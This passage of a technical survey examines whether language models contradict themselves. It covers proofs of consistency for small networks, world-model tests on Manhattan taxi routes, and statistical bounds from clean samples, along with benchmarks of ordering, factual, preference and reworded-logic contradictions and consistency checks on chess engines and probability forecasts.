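Every consistent network satisfies this condition for some choice of scores. If all the network's answers fit a single order, we can choose scores that follow this order and lie very far apart. Each d then has the same sign as the score difference and is less than twice its size, which is equivalent to the condition. The hard part is finding scores that allow a short proof.

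The simplest such proof would show that the largest error is smaller than the smallest gap between two scores. This gets harder as the list of people grows. If the scores of 1,000 people lie within a range of 10, at least two of them differ by no more than 10/999, so the error must stay below about 0.01 for every pair. The proof can also fail when the network's answers contain no cycle. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal have scores of 3, 2 and 0, and errors can reach 1.5. The network may put Ben above Ada, but it cannot reverse either of the other comparisons, so its answers still form an order. A better proof would take the size of each gap into account.

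The networks that find the largest of four numbers contain something like s. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 on average each time the number increases by one, and the structureless noise corresponds to e. To prove that a similar network never ranks people in a circle, we would need the bound on noise that Gross and colleagues found hard to obtain without a lot of computation.

If the input consists only of two names, we can avoid this difficulty by running the network on every pair. For 1,000 people, that takes 999,000 runs, followed by a search for cycles. But a language model's input also includes other text x, so the error becomes e(a, b, x). With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᴸ texts of length L, so a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁵¹ texts of ten tokens. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a March 2025 episode of the podcast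 AXRP, Gross told Filan that checking every input takes about a minute for a network that finds the largest of four numbers. He estimated that for the largest of 20, it would take roughly as long as training GPT-4.

The scores must also be the same for every x. Otherwise the network could rank people consistently after any one text and still produce a cycle over a conversation, because each new claim changes the text that comes before the next claim.

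### Which statement to prove

For ordering claims, we know we want to prove that they never form a cycle. Filan pointed out that for large models, it is not obvious which statement to prove, aside from the difficulty of proving it. Gross thought choosing the statement was a much smaller problem than proving it. One could start with a weak substitute for safety, such as that a second model, asked whether an output is dangerous, always answers no. A short enough proof of this would show which parts of the network matter for the result, and people could use that understanding to judge the property they care about.

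Filan was not convinced that a bound on average performance would help with a rare catastrophic output. Gross replied that one can prove the statement for a much wider range of inputs, such as all sequences up to a certain length, though the proof is harder. He did not expect short proofs about models as companies deploy them today, but he thought they might be possible for very high-stakes uses if developers were willing to change the model to make proofs easier.

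Gross preferred to prove things about a model's outputs. A general model could write a small program for a critical task, along with a proof that the program does what it should, and a proof checker could verify the proof without any information about the model. Filan objected that aviation still relies on pilots and air traffic controllers, apparently because nobody can write a program that does their work as well. Some critical tasks may therefore need a system too complicated to prove things about.

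This objection is weaker for consistency, because a mask works however complicated the model is. We need the claims to be in a language in which a program can test them, but this restricts only the model's output.

Gross also gave a reason to prove that a failure never happens, not just that it is rare. If we prove that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button, we have also proved that no attacker can run arbitrary code in it, since such code could print without a click. Proving only that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule out the attack.

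### Routes that fit no map

Without a proof, we have to test the network's outputs, and checking them one at a time can miss contradictions between them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, each network had to produce a list of directions such as "north" or "south-east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and a third from random walks through the streets. Nearly all their predicted next turns were legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid.

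We can read each turn as an assertion that a street leads in that direction. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a single map that fits 6,400 routes from the network trained on random walks. They kept the 4,580 intersections in their true places, allowed at most one street in each direction from an intersection, limited street length, and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. The network's error rate alone does not explain the impossible map, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

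A test of single turns misses this. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns of 1,000 rows until every column is full, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Their distinction test compares two different situations to find continuations that are legal in only one of them. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's own differences that are real.

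| Training data | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | About 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | About 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect network would score 1 on every test. The low scores coincided with failures in use. When the experimenters replaced 10% of the turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the network trained on shortest routes completed 6% of its routes correctly, down from 99%. The network trained on random walks still completed 51% when they replaced 75% of the turns.

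A similar test on large language models used puzzles about three people in three seats. When two different lists of clues leave the same seating arrangements possible, a model should give the same verdict under both lists on whether a further statement could be true. If it gives different verdicts, at least one is wrong. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating completely, but scored only 0.21 on compression. The best of the eight models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 0.53.

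Later training methods improved the taxi results. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks to predict both the next turn and their own next internal state. These networks reached a compression score of 0.71 on the random walks.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reanalysed the original random-walk network and explained its failures differently. They found that its internal activity contains an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could read off the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. They could also alter the encoded position and make the network choose its next turn as if the taxi were elsewhere. The network fails because it stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. When the signal for the current position is weak, interference can activate the pattern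 for a different intersection, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there.

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes. The network correctly registered that both routes in every pair led to the same place, but 94 pairs still failed the compression test because of errors in the continuations. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

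In terms of the pair-comparing network, the scores s were largely sound, and the contradictions came from an error e that was occasionally too large. Finding a consistent order inside a model therefore doesn't guarantee consistent answers unless we also bound the error the model can make when using that order.

### What clean samples can establish

Suppose we draw N transcripts independently and find no contradiction in any of them. If the true probability of a contradiction is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting it equal to 5% gives the largest p that we cannot reject with 95% confidence:

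p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

300 clean transcripts put the contradiction rate below about 1%, and lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million clean transcripts. The number needed does not depend on how many inputs are possible, so sampling can take far fewer runs than testing every input. For the networks that find the largest number, correct answers on all of 59 random inputs would support an accuracy of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The proof that checks simplified inputs certifies a similar accuracy without the risk of a misleading random sample.

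The calculation assumes that the program or person checking the transcripts notices every contradiction. If the checker misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/N. The bound also holds only for the distribution from which we drew the prompts. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network's signal became especially weak when the network had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test that produced the impossible map.

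We can estimate the rate of very rare contradictions by importance sampling, which means sampling from a modified model that produces them more often and correcting for the change. If μ(t) is the probability of transcript t under the original model and ν(t) its probability under the modified one, we give each contradictory transcript the weight μ(t)/ν(t) and every other transcript zero, then average the weights over all samples. If the original model contradicts itself once in a million transcripts and the modified one half the time, the contradictory transcripts have an average weight of two in a million. A few hundred samples may then give a usable estimate, provided the weights do not vary too much. But if the modified model never produces some type of contradiction, the estimate leaves it out, and we cannot detect the omission from the samples.

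Probabilistic model checking calculates probabilities without drawing samples. Dennis Gross (not Jason Gross), Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) built a tool for this called LLMchecker, described in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. Starting from a given text, the tool follows the most likely next tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches k. It assigns the remaining probability to a dead end and repeats the process for each new text up to a fixed length. A standard model checker then computes the exact probability that some event happens in this tree, or that some condition always holds. The condition could be "the claims so far contain no cycle", though the paper's experiments dealt with gendered terms, sentiment, readability and copied text.

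The tree grows quickly. For five tokens after "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15, the language model Mistral-7B produced about 255,000 states, and encoding and checking them took more than 13 hours. Five tokens is roughly the length of one height claim. The dead ends can also hold most of the probability. If each step keeps 80%, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, remains in the tree after five steps. The longest runs, of ten tokens, used α = 0.6, which can leave as little as 0.6%, or less where three tokens together did not reach the threshold. A result of zero therefore rules out the event only within the tree. A valid upper bound must also include the probability of the dead ends, as BEAVER's bound does for its unexplored branches.

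### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of false outputs from language models, that mathematical logic makes inconsistencies "fundamentally unavoidable", so no amount of proof or testing can rule them out. They rely mainly on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent formal theory with a suitable set of axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. They argue that a language model is a complex formal system and so cannot verify that its own output is consistent.

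But the theorem is about what a theory can prove, and it assumes that the theory is consistent. It does not imply that the theory contains a contradiction, or that its consistency cannot be proved from outside the theory. The generator with a mask is a counterexample to the claim that a text generator must contradict itself. It never produces a cycle, and we proved this in a few lines by reasoning from outside the generator.

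Gödel's theorem may not apply to a language of height claims, which contains no arithmetic, but a generator can also avoid contradiction in a language where the theorem does apply. An example is a generator that prints a sentence of arithmetic only after a program has found a proof of it from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Set theory proves that these axioms are consistent, so the generator never contradicts itself. Gödel's theorem implies that it never prints the true sentence expressing the consistency of its axioms, but omitting a true sentence is not a contradiction.

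Li and colleagues give two further reasons. The first is that a model writes token by token and cannot check the whole text for consistency as it goes. The masked generator also writes token by token, but it needs only a table of earlier claims to make this check. The second is that no general method can predict when a program will stop, so a model might go on writing forever. However, consistency is a safety property, and we can maintain it at every step without knowing how many there will be.

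Other impossibility results concern false answers. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) considers any list of models that a program can enumerate, and constructs a computable set of correct answers for which every model on the list gets infinitely many questions wrong. The construction goes through the questions one by one, adding models as it proceeds, and picks a correct answer that differs from those of all the models added so far. A model's answers may still all be compatible with one another, like those of a generator that sticks to a false order of heights. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) disputes how much the result matters in practice. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) has its own impossibility results, but states that they do not follow from Gödel's theorems, which it treats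 only as a historical analogy.

Gödel's work does make contradictions unavoidable under one requirement. Suppose a program must answer every yes-or-no question about whole numbers, always gives the same answer to the same question, and takes the basic laws of addition and multiplication as background facts. If its answers were consistent with these laws, they would form a complete and consistent theory that a program can compute. Rosser's stronger version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a theory, so some finite set of the program's answers must contradict the basic laws. A program that may answer "I cannot say" does not face this problem.

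## Ordering and fact questions put to large language models

Nobody can yet prove that a commercial language model is consistent, as we can for a very small network, so researchers ask large models many related questions and check whether the answers can all be true. In the tests below, each question is normally a separate prompt, so the model cannot see its other answers and the tests measure consistency across runs. A model might be more consistent within one conversation, because its earlier answers are part of the input, but these tests don't measure that.

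### Dates, places and a family tree

Lin and colleagues gave their 12 models sets of 11 to 51 items. The sets included 20 artworks released between 2000 and 2009, 20 early historical figures such as the Norman writer Wace, 20 recent figures such as Steve Jobs, 20 US cities, 51 US states (presumably counting Washington, D.C.) and an invented family of 11 people. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, which makes 380 questions for 20 items. For dates, the model had to reason step by step and then answer "before" or "after". For places, it had to choose one of four directions, such as "northeast". Each direction orders the pair both east to west and north to south, so the places produce two graphs.

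In a graph of dates, an arrow runs from the earlier item to the later one. Lin and colleagues put the N items in an order, count the arrows that point backwards, and compute

inconsistency score = backward arrows / (N(N − 1)/2).

The ideal order has the fewest backward arrows, but finding it is the NP-hard feedback arc set problem again, so they sort the items by number of incoming arrows instead. The score is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum. If the model has answered every question, the score is zero exactly when all the answers fit a single order.

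The score can exceed 50% because the model gives two answers for each pair, while the denominator counts each pair once. If the two answers conflict, one of their arrows points backwards however the items are ordered. A model that contradicts itself on more than half of the pairs therefore scores above 50%, and one that answers "before" to every question scores 100%. Longer cycles also count, so a model that puts three items in a circle and gives the same verdict on each pair in both orders scores 67%. A high score alone does not show whether the model contradicts itself on single pairs or only over longer cycles.

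| Model | Artworks | Early figures | Recent figures | Cities, east–west | Cities, north–south | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.68% | 9.50% | 1.05% | 0% | 1.1% | 9.80% |
| GPT-4o | 4.21% | 13.68% | 1.07% | 0% | 0% | 13.73% |
| o4-mini | 14.74% | 14.74% | 3.68% | 0.53% | 1.05% | 1.96% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.94% | 25.93% | 27.03% | 82.2% | 25.5% | 68.63% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.00% | 67.37% | 64.21% | 62.63% | 63.68% | 13.73% |
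| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.38% | 83.73% | 64.36% | 82.4% | 59.4% | 84.31% |

DeepSeek-R1's 1.05% on recent figures corresponds to two backward arrows among 380 answers. GPT-4o's answers about the 20 cities all fit one map.

For the family tree, the prompt states ten relationships that determine all the others, so Lin and colleagues instead measure the share of answers that conflict with those ten. All the family scores are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that o4-mini got 2 answers out of 102 wrong. Most errors involved in-laws or a person's gender. DeepSeek-R1, for example, made one person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

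### What raises the scores

Lin and colleagues read the models' responses and found several causes of inconsistency. Some models gave different dates for the same event in different responses, and some tended to answer "before" rather than "after" regardless of the question. Others analysed the two items in reverse order and then did not reverse the answer.

Many models also made mistakes when comparing negative numbers. Longitudes in the United States are negative when measured in degrees east, so the models had to compare values such as −82° and −91°. Llama-3-8B scored 82.2% on east–west comparisons of cities but only 25.5% on north–south ones. A wrong rule for negative numbers doesn't create cycles by itself, because a model that always placed −91° east of −82° would produce a consistent mirror image of the country. These models must therefore have handled the sign differently from one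 question to the next. Their scores partly reflect unreliable arithmetic, and they may have had the cities' locations right.

The score probably also depends on the answers allowed, since a model could not reply "in the same year" or "I cannot say". Twenty artworks from ten years include at least ten pairs from the same year, and a model that knows only the years has to guess which work in each pair came first. If it guesses independently each time, its two answers about such a pair conflict half the time, which adds at least 2.6 percentage points to the score on average. The conflicting answers are still contradictions, because the model asserts both, but it might have avoided them if it had been able to abstain.

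### Repairing the answers

Lin and colleagues tried two ways to turn inconsistent answers into a consistent order. One takes the order used for the score and flips every backward arrow. The other gives each item i a coordinate xᵢ, and gives each claim that i comes before j the energy

max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ).

The energy is zero if j lies at least one unit after i, and it grows the further j falls short of that. Gradient descent then repeatedly shifts the coordinates to lower the total energy and seek the best compromise. As long as no two coordinates are equal, the result is consistent, because each item has a single coordinate.

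The total energy can reach zero exactly when the claims contain no cycle. Without a cycle, we can space the items one unit apart in a suitable order. But suppose the model claims that Ada was born before Ben, Ben before Cal, and Cal before Ada. The three energies add up to at least

(1 + x_Ada − x_Ben) + (1 + x_Ben − x_Cal) + (1 + x_Cal − x_Ada) = 3,

wherever we put the three people, because the coordinates cancel.

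This method penalises a backward claim more heavily if the two items are far apart, so it does not necessarily minimise the number of backward claims. For DeepSeek-V2-16B's answers on recent figures, the fitted order scored 112%, with 213 backward claims out of 380, so the opposite order would have had fewer. Across all models and sets, however, the scores from the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.98.

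To test the energy method, Lin and colleagues took the true comparisons between states and reversed some of them at random. When they reversed only a few, the method recovered the true order almost exactly. Random errors are easier to correct because the correct claims about the same items outnumber them. Neither method uses information about the truth, so neither would change a set of answers that described a mirror image of the country, since those answers would contain no cycles. The repaired map from GPT-4o's answers resembled the United States with some states out of place, and the one from Qwen2-7B's looked almost random.

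True comparisons can correct a repaired order. Correcting GPT-4o's order of the states took 14 true comparisons from east to west and 22 from north to south, out of 1,275 pairs in each direction. But the procedure uses the full true order to decide which comparisons to correct, so only someone who already knew the answer could follow it.

Another way to get a consistent order is to ask for the whole list at once, since a list that names each item once cannot contain a cycle, although two lists from separate conversations can still disagree. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, had GPT-4.1 sort twentieth-century events after checking that it could correctly date each one. It sorted every pair of events correctly, but only 45% of the lists of five and none of the lists of 20. Nearly all of the longer lists were therefore consistent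 but false. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, sorted up to 43 US presidents without error.

### The same comparison asked backwards

The shortest cycle has two claims. To look for such cycles, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" about 4,834 pairs. They used a language model to remove pairs for which the same answer to both questions could be correct. They drew ten answers to each question and counted a pair as a systematic contradiction only if the shares of correct answers to the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type.

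GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself on 13.49% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget had the lowest rate, 0.04% (two pairs).

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. One response gave the correct reason, that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat is in the Southern. But the model also answered no 126 times out of 200 when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, and one response gave the reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents. If we draw one answer to each question at random, the two contradict each other about 63% of the time.

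The published rates exclude contradictions that occur less consistently. If a model always answers one question correctly but gets the reverse question right only 60% of the time, it contradicts itself 40% of the time, but the pair isn't counted because a 40-point difference is too small. Letting models answer "N/A" reduced the rate slightly for most models. More thinking time did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly with a much larger thinking budget, because it made up reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer.

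### Preferences and moral judgements

People also use language models to judge which of two texts is better. If "better" refers to one scale, such as coherence, these verdicts are ordering claims and should not form cycles. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured this by drawing random groups of K items and computing the share without a cycle. They tested ten models on judging the coherence of summaries, the relevance of documents and the order of events in stories.

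When the models answered directly, between 68% and 97% of groups of five were free of cycles, depending on the model and task, compared with about 12% for coin tosses. When they reasoned step by step before each verdict, the cycle-free share fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and stayed the same in the other. For Llama-2-13B on the order of events, it fell from 95% to 61%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning applies a different standard to each comparison, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with "south of". These are older models, and the results on presidents show that reasoning can greatly help newer models when they have to produce a single list.

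A high share of groups without cycles can also be misleading. If a model always prefers the text it reads first, and each pair is shown once in the order of a fixed list, its verdicts reproduce that list and contain no cycle. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested pairs with the two texts swapped. On summaries, Mistral-7B had no cycle in 95% of groups but gave the same verdict after a swap for only 60% of pairs. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), other research also finds that cycles in models' preferences are common, especially in weaker models.

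In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. Each model saw six sets of examples in two presentation orders, giving 60 sets of choices in total. In 36 of them, the model's more likely choice for every pair fitted a single ranking. In only 8 of those 36, the model also made each choice with a probability of at least 90%. Swapping the order changed the ranking, or the list of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. The researchers read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, before any reasoning, so the results may differ for models that reason first.

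Averaging each model's probabilities over all 12 sets made four of the five models appear to have a stable ranking, but it hid cycles that were present in the individual sets. Majority voting can have the opposite effect, creating a cycle out of consistent rankings. A test of consistency should therefore use the individual answers a model gives, not their average.

### Accuracy and consistency across rewordings

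Answers about facts and inferences can contradict each other even when no ordering is involved. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. Each family has a basic question and four rewordings whose answers follow from the basic question's answer. One basic question states that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the first statement with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." A second version asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet, and a third asks whether the ground is not wet, which reverses the correct answer. The fourth uses the passive voice, which changes only the style. Some families instead restate a claim about "all" or "some", or apply De Morgan's laws, which turn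 "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B".

A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct.

| Model | Basic question correct | All five correct | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
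| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

If GPT-5.4-mini were 98.9% accurate on every version and its errors were independent, it would get about 95% of families completely right. It actually gets 60.3% completely right, because its accuracy is much lower on some rewordings than on the basic question. Moving or adding negations causes most of the drop, while changing the style has little effect.

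This measure tests accuracy as well as consistency, since a model whose five answers were all wrong but compatible would fail it. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly but only 60.3% of whole families, so in 38.6% of families it answered the basic question correctly and an equivalent or opposite one wrongly. The same calculation gives 12.3% for GPT-5.4 and 1.7% for o4-mini. These are lower bounds on the share of families with conflicting answers, because a model can also get the basic question wrong and another question in the family right.

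More reasoning affected GPT-5.4 unevenly. Its share of fully correct families rose from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", where it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. That answer contradicts a "yes" to an equivalent question if it is a claim about what follows from the premises, but not if it is a refusal to answer. If it is a refusal, GPT-5.4 at high effort may be more consistent than the table suggests. The questions come from templates, and people would rarely phrase a question with two or three negations.

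High consistency does not guarantee accuracy. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of finance questions, for example with the answer options reordered or the question translated. When a model scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for agreement with itself on a question, 5.8% of its answers were wrong, compared with 33.7% of the others. But these consistent answers still made up 60% of the 2,014 errors, so a filter that accepts consistent answers would miss most errors. Asking a second model does not solve this problem, because the two models shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as they would have if their mistakes were independent.

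### Testing the probabilities of single words

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistencies in the probabilities a model assigns to the next word. Their framework, MODELLOG, treats "this word is an acceptable continuation" as a statement that can be true or false. It derives the statement's probability from the model's next-word probabilities and adjusts for the number of other plausible words. It then computes how likely a logical rule is to hold under these probabilities.

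Suppose p₁ is the probability that "dog" is acceptable after "A Golden Retriever is a", and p₂ the probability for "mammal". The rule "if dog, then mammal" fails only if the first is acceptable and the second is not, so it holds with probability

1 − p₁(1 − p₂).

With two fair coins, this is 75%. A model passes an example if it does better than the coins.

Richardson and colleagues ran a set of such tests, called ProbCT, on 12 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. These models had been trained only to continue text, not to answer questions. For negation, the rule was that a word should fit either a sentence or its negation, but not both. The models passed 16% to 23% of these examples. They passed 9% to 32% of the examples that put one place in two countries, which cannot both be right. On transitivity, larger models generally did worse. Gemma-3's pass rate fell from 81%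 for the smallest version to 40% for the largest.

A failure on this test is weaker evidence of contradiction than two conflicting answers. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.7, the rule about dogs and mammals holds with probability 73%, so the model fails even though it assigns both true statements a high probability. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, the probability is 91%, so a model that gives both words a low probability passes. This may explain much of the decline with size, since on such rules the larger Gemma-3 models gave the specific word a higher probability than the general one, while the smallest gave it a lower one. Similarly, a model fails the negation test if it gives a word a high probability in both sentences, which could lead to a contradiction, or a low probability in both, which could not.

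### Models from autumn 2026

The best available evidence on the newest models comes from a reliability test. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or following simple rules. They drew six answers to each prompt and estimated how often at least one of four tries would be correct, and how often all four would be. The difference between these two figures is the chance that four tries include both a right and a wrong answer, which is a contradiction if the model states both as true.

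| Model | One try correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct | Right and wrong answers mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 31.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol differ in single-try accuracy by only half a percentage point, but Sol gives a mix of right and wrong answers to the same prompt about six times as often. Astra's errors are mostly stable. On about 2.1% of prompts, all four of its tries are wrong, and checking whether the answers agree would often miss these errors.

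The last column is only an approximate measure of contradiction. It includes refusals and answers that ran out of space, which affected Claude Fable 5.2 but neither of the GPT models in the table. It omits cases where a model gives two different wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one earlier model had failed, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably lower. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and these provide little evidence about whether a model's statements in a long text are consistent with one another.

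### What a low rate means for "never"

Claude 3.7 Sonnet systematically contradicted itself on two pairs out of 4,834. At that rate, a user who tries about 1,700 new pairs has an even chance of finding at least one contradiction. These contradictions are easy to reproduce. When Arcuschin and colleagues drew many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the contradictory pairs on average still met their criteria. Greedy decoding would probably not remove these contradictions, since the wrong answer to at least one of the two questions is usually at least as likely as the right one.

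Even a perfect result would not have shown that a model never contradicts itself. If the pairs were a random sample and none had failed, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.06%. GPT-4o's perfect map covers only 20 cities and one way of asking about them.

Software around the model can keep ordering claims consistent by asking the model for a full ordered list once, storing it, and answering every later comparison from it. The answers then cannot contradict each other, although they will repeat any error in the list. Gu and Chen's questions are harder to handle this way. The software would have to recognise that "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" makes the same claim as "If it is raining, then the ground is wet", which requires working out what each sentence means.

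## Chess evaluations and probability forecasts

Researchers knew the right answers to most of the questions in the tests above. Nobody can look up the value of a complicated chess position, though, or the chance that a party will win an election ten years from now. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing models on such questions by comparing their answers with each other. Each check is a rule of the form

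if P(x₁, …, xₙ), then Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

where f(x) is the model's answer to question x. P is a relation between the questions that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that the true answers must then satisfy. For example, Argentina can only win the World Cup if it survives the group stage, so a model must give surviving the group stage at least as high a probability as winning. If it doesn't, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

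### Positions with the same value

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position with a number from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win). Fluri and colleagues looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value but that Leela rated differently. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Swapping the two players' positions doesn't change it either. Playing the only legal move cannot affect who should win, and playing the best move should not affect it either.

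| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

If two ratings of the same value differ by d, at least one of them is off by at least d/2, so a difference of 0.5 proves an error of at least 0.25. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move lets White go for checkmate.

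Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. In random positions, 0.01% of ratings differed by more than 0.75. This share rose to between 0.08% and 0.2% when a genetic algorithm searched for failures by repeatedly modifying positions to make the ratings differ more. Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, also failed each kind of check in some positions.

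### Forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues ran similar tests on forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked about events and their opposites, asked the same question in different words, and asked for quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028 and later years. They also tested Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A). They scored violations from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

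| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable. For an event and its opposite, a strong violation means the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. The score for Bayes' rule is a square root, so a strong violation only requires the two products to differ by more than 0.04. GPT-4's high rate on Bayes' rule may therefore be due as much to the scoring as to the difficulty of the rule.

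Reducing one kind of violation did not reduce the others. Prompting GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together cut strong violations between opposite questions to 2.9%, but those between rewordings rose to 17.3%.

Legal decisions are also hard to check, because if a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether the suspect would have committed a crime on bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions in which the record was clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail but approved it when the record was worse. They also tested a small classifier that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact the classifier weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

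### Incoherent probabilities as losing bets

Forecasts are *probabilistically coherent* if they satisfy the laws of probability. Incoherence is a form of contradiction. For example, "A has a probability of 0.60" and "not-A has a probability of 0.50" cannot both be true, given the background fact that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1.

A forecaster that makes this mistake can be certain to lose money on bets. Suppose it is willing to buy or sell bets at prices equal to its probabilities. It pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if A happens, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if A does not happen. The two tickets cost 1.10, and exactly one pays out, so the forecaster loses 0.10 whether or not A happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses the same numbers. If the forecaster's probabilities were 0.60 and 0.30 instead, it would sell both tickets for 0.90 and then have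 to pay out 1.

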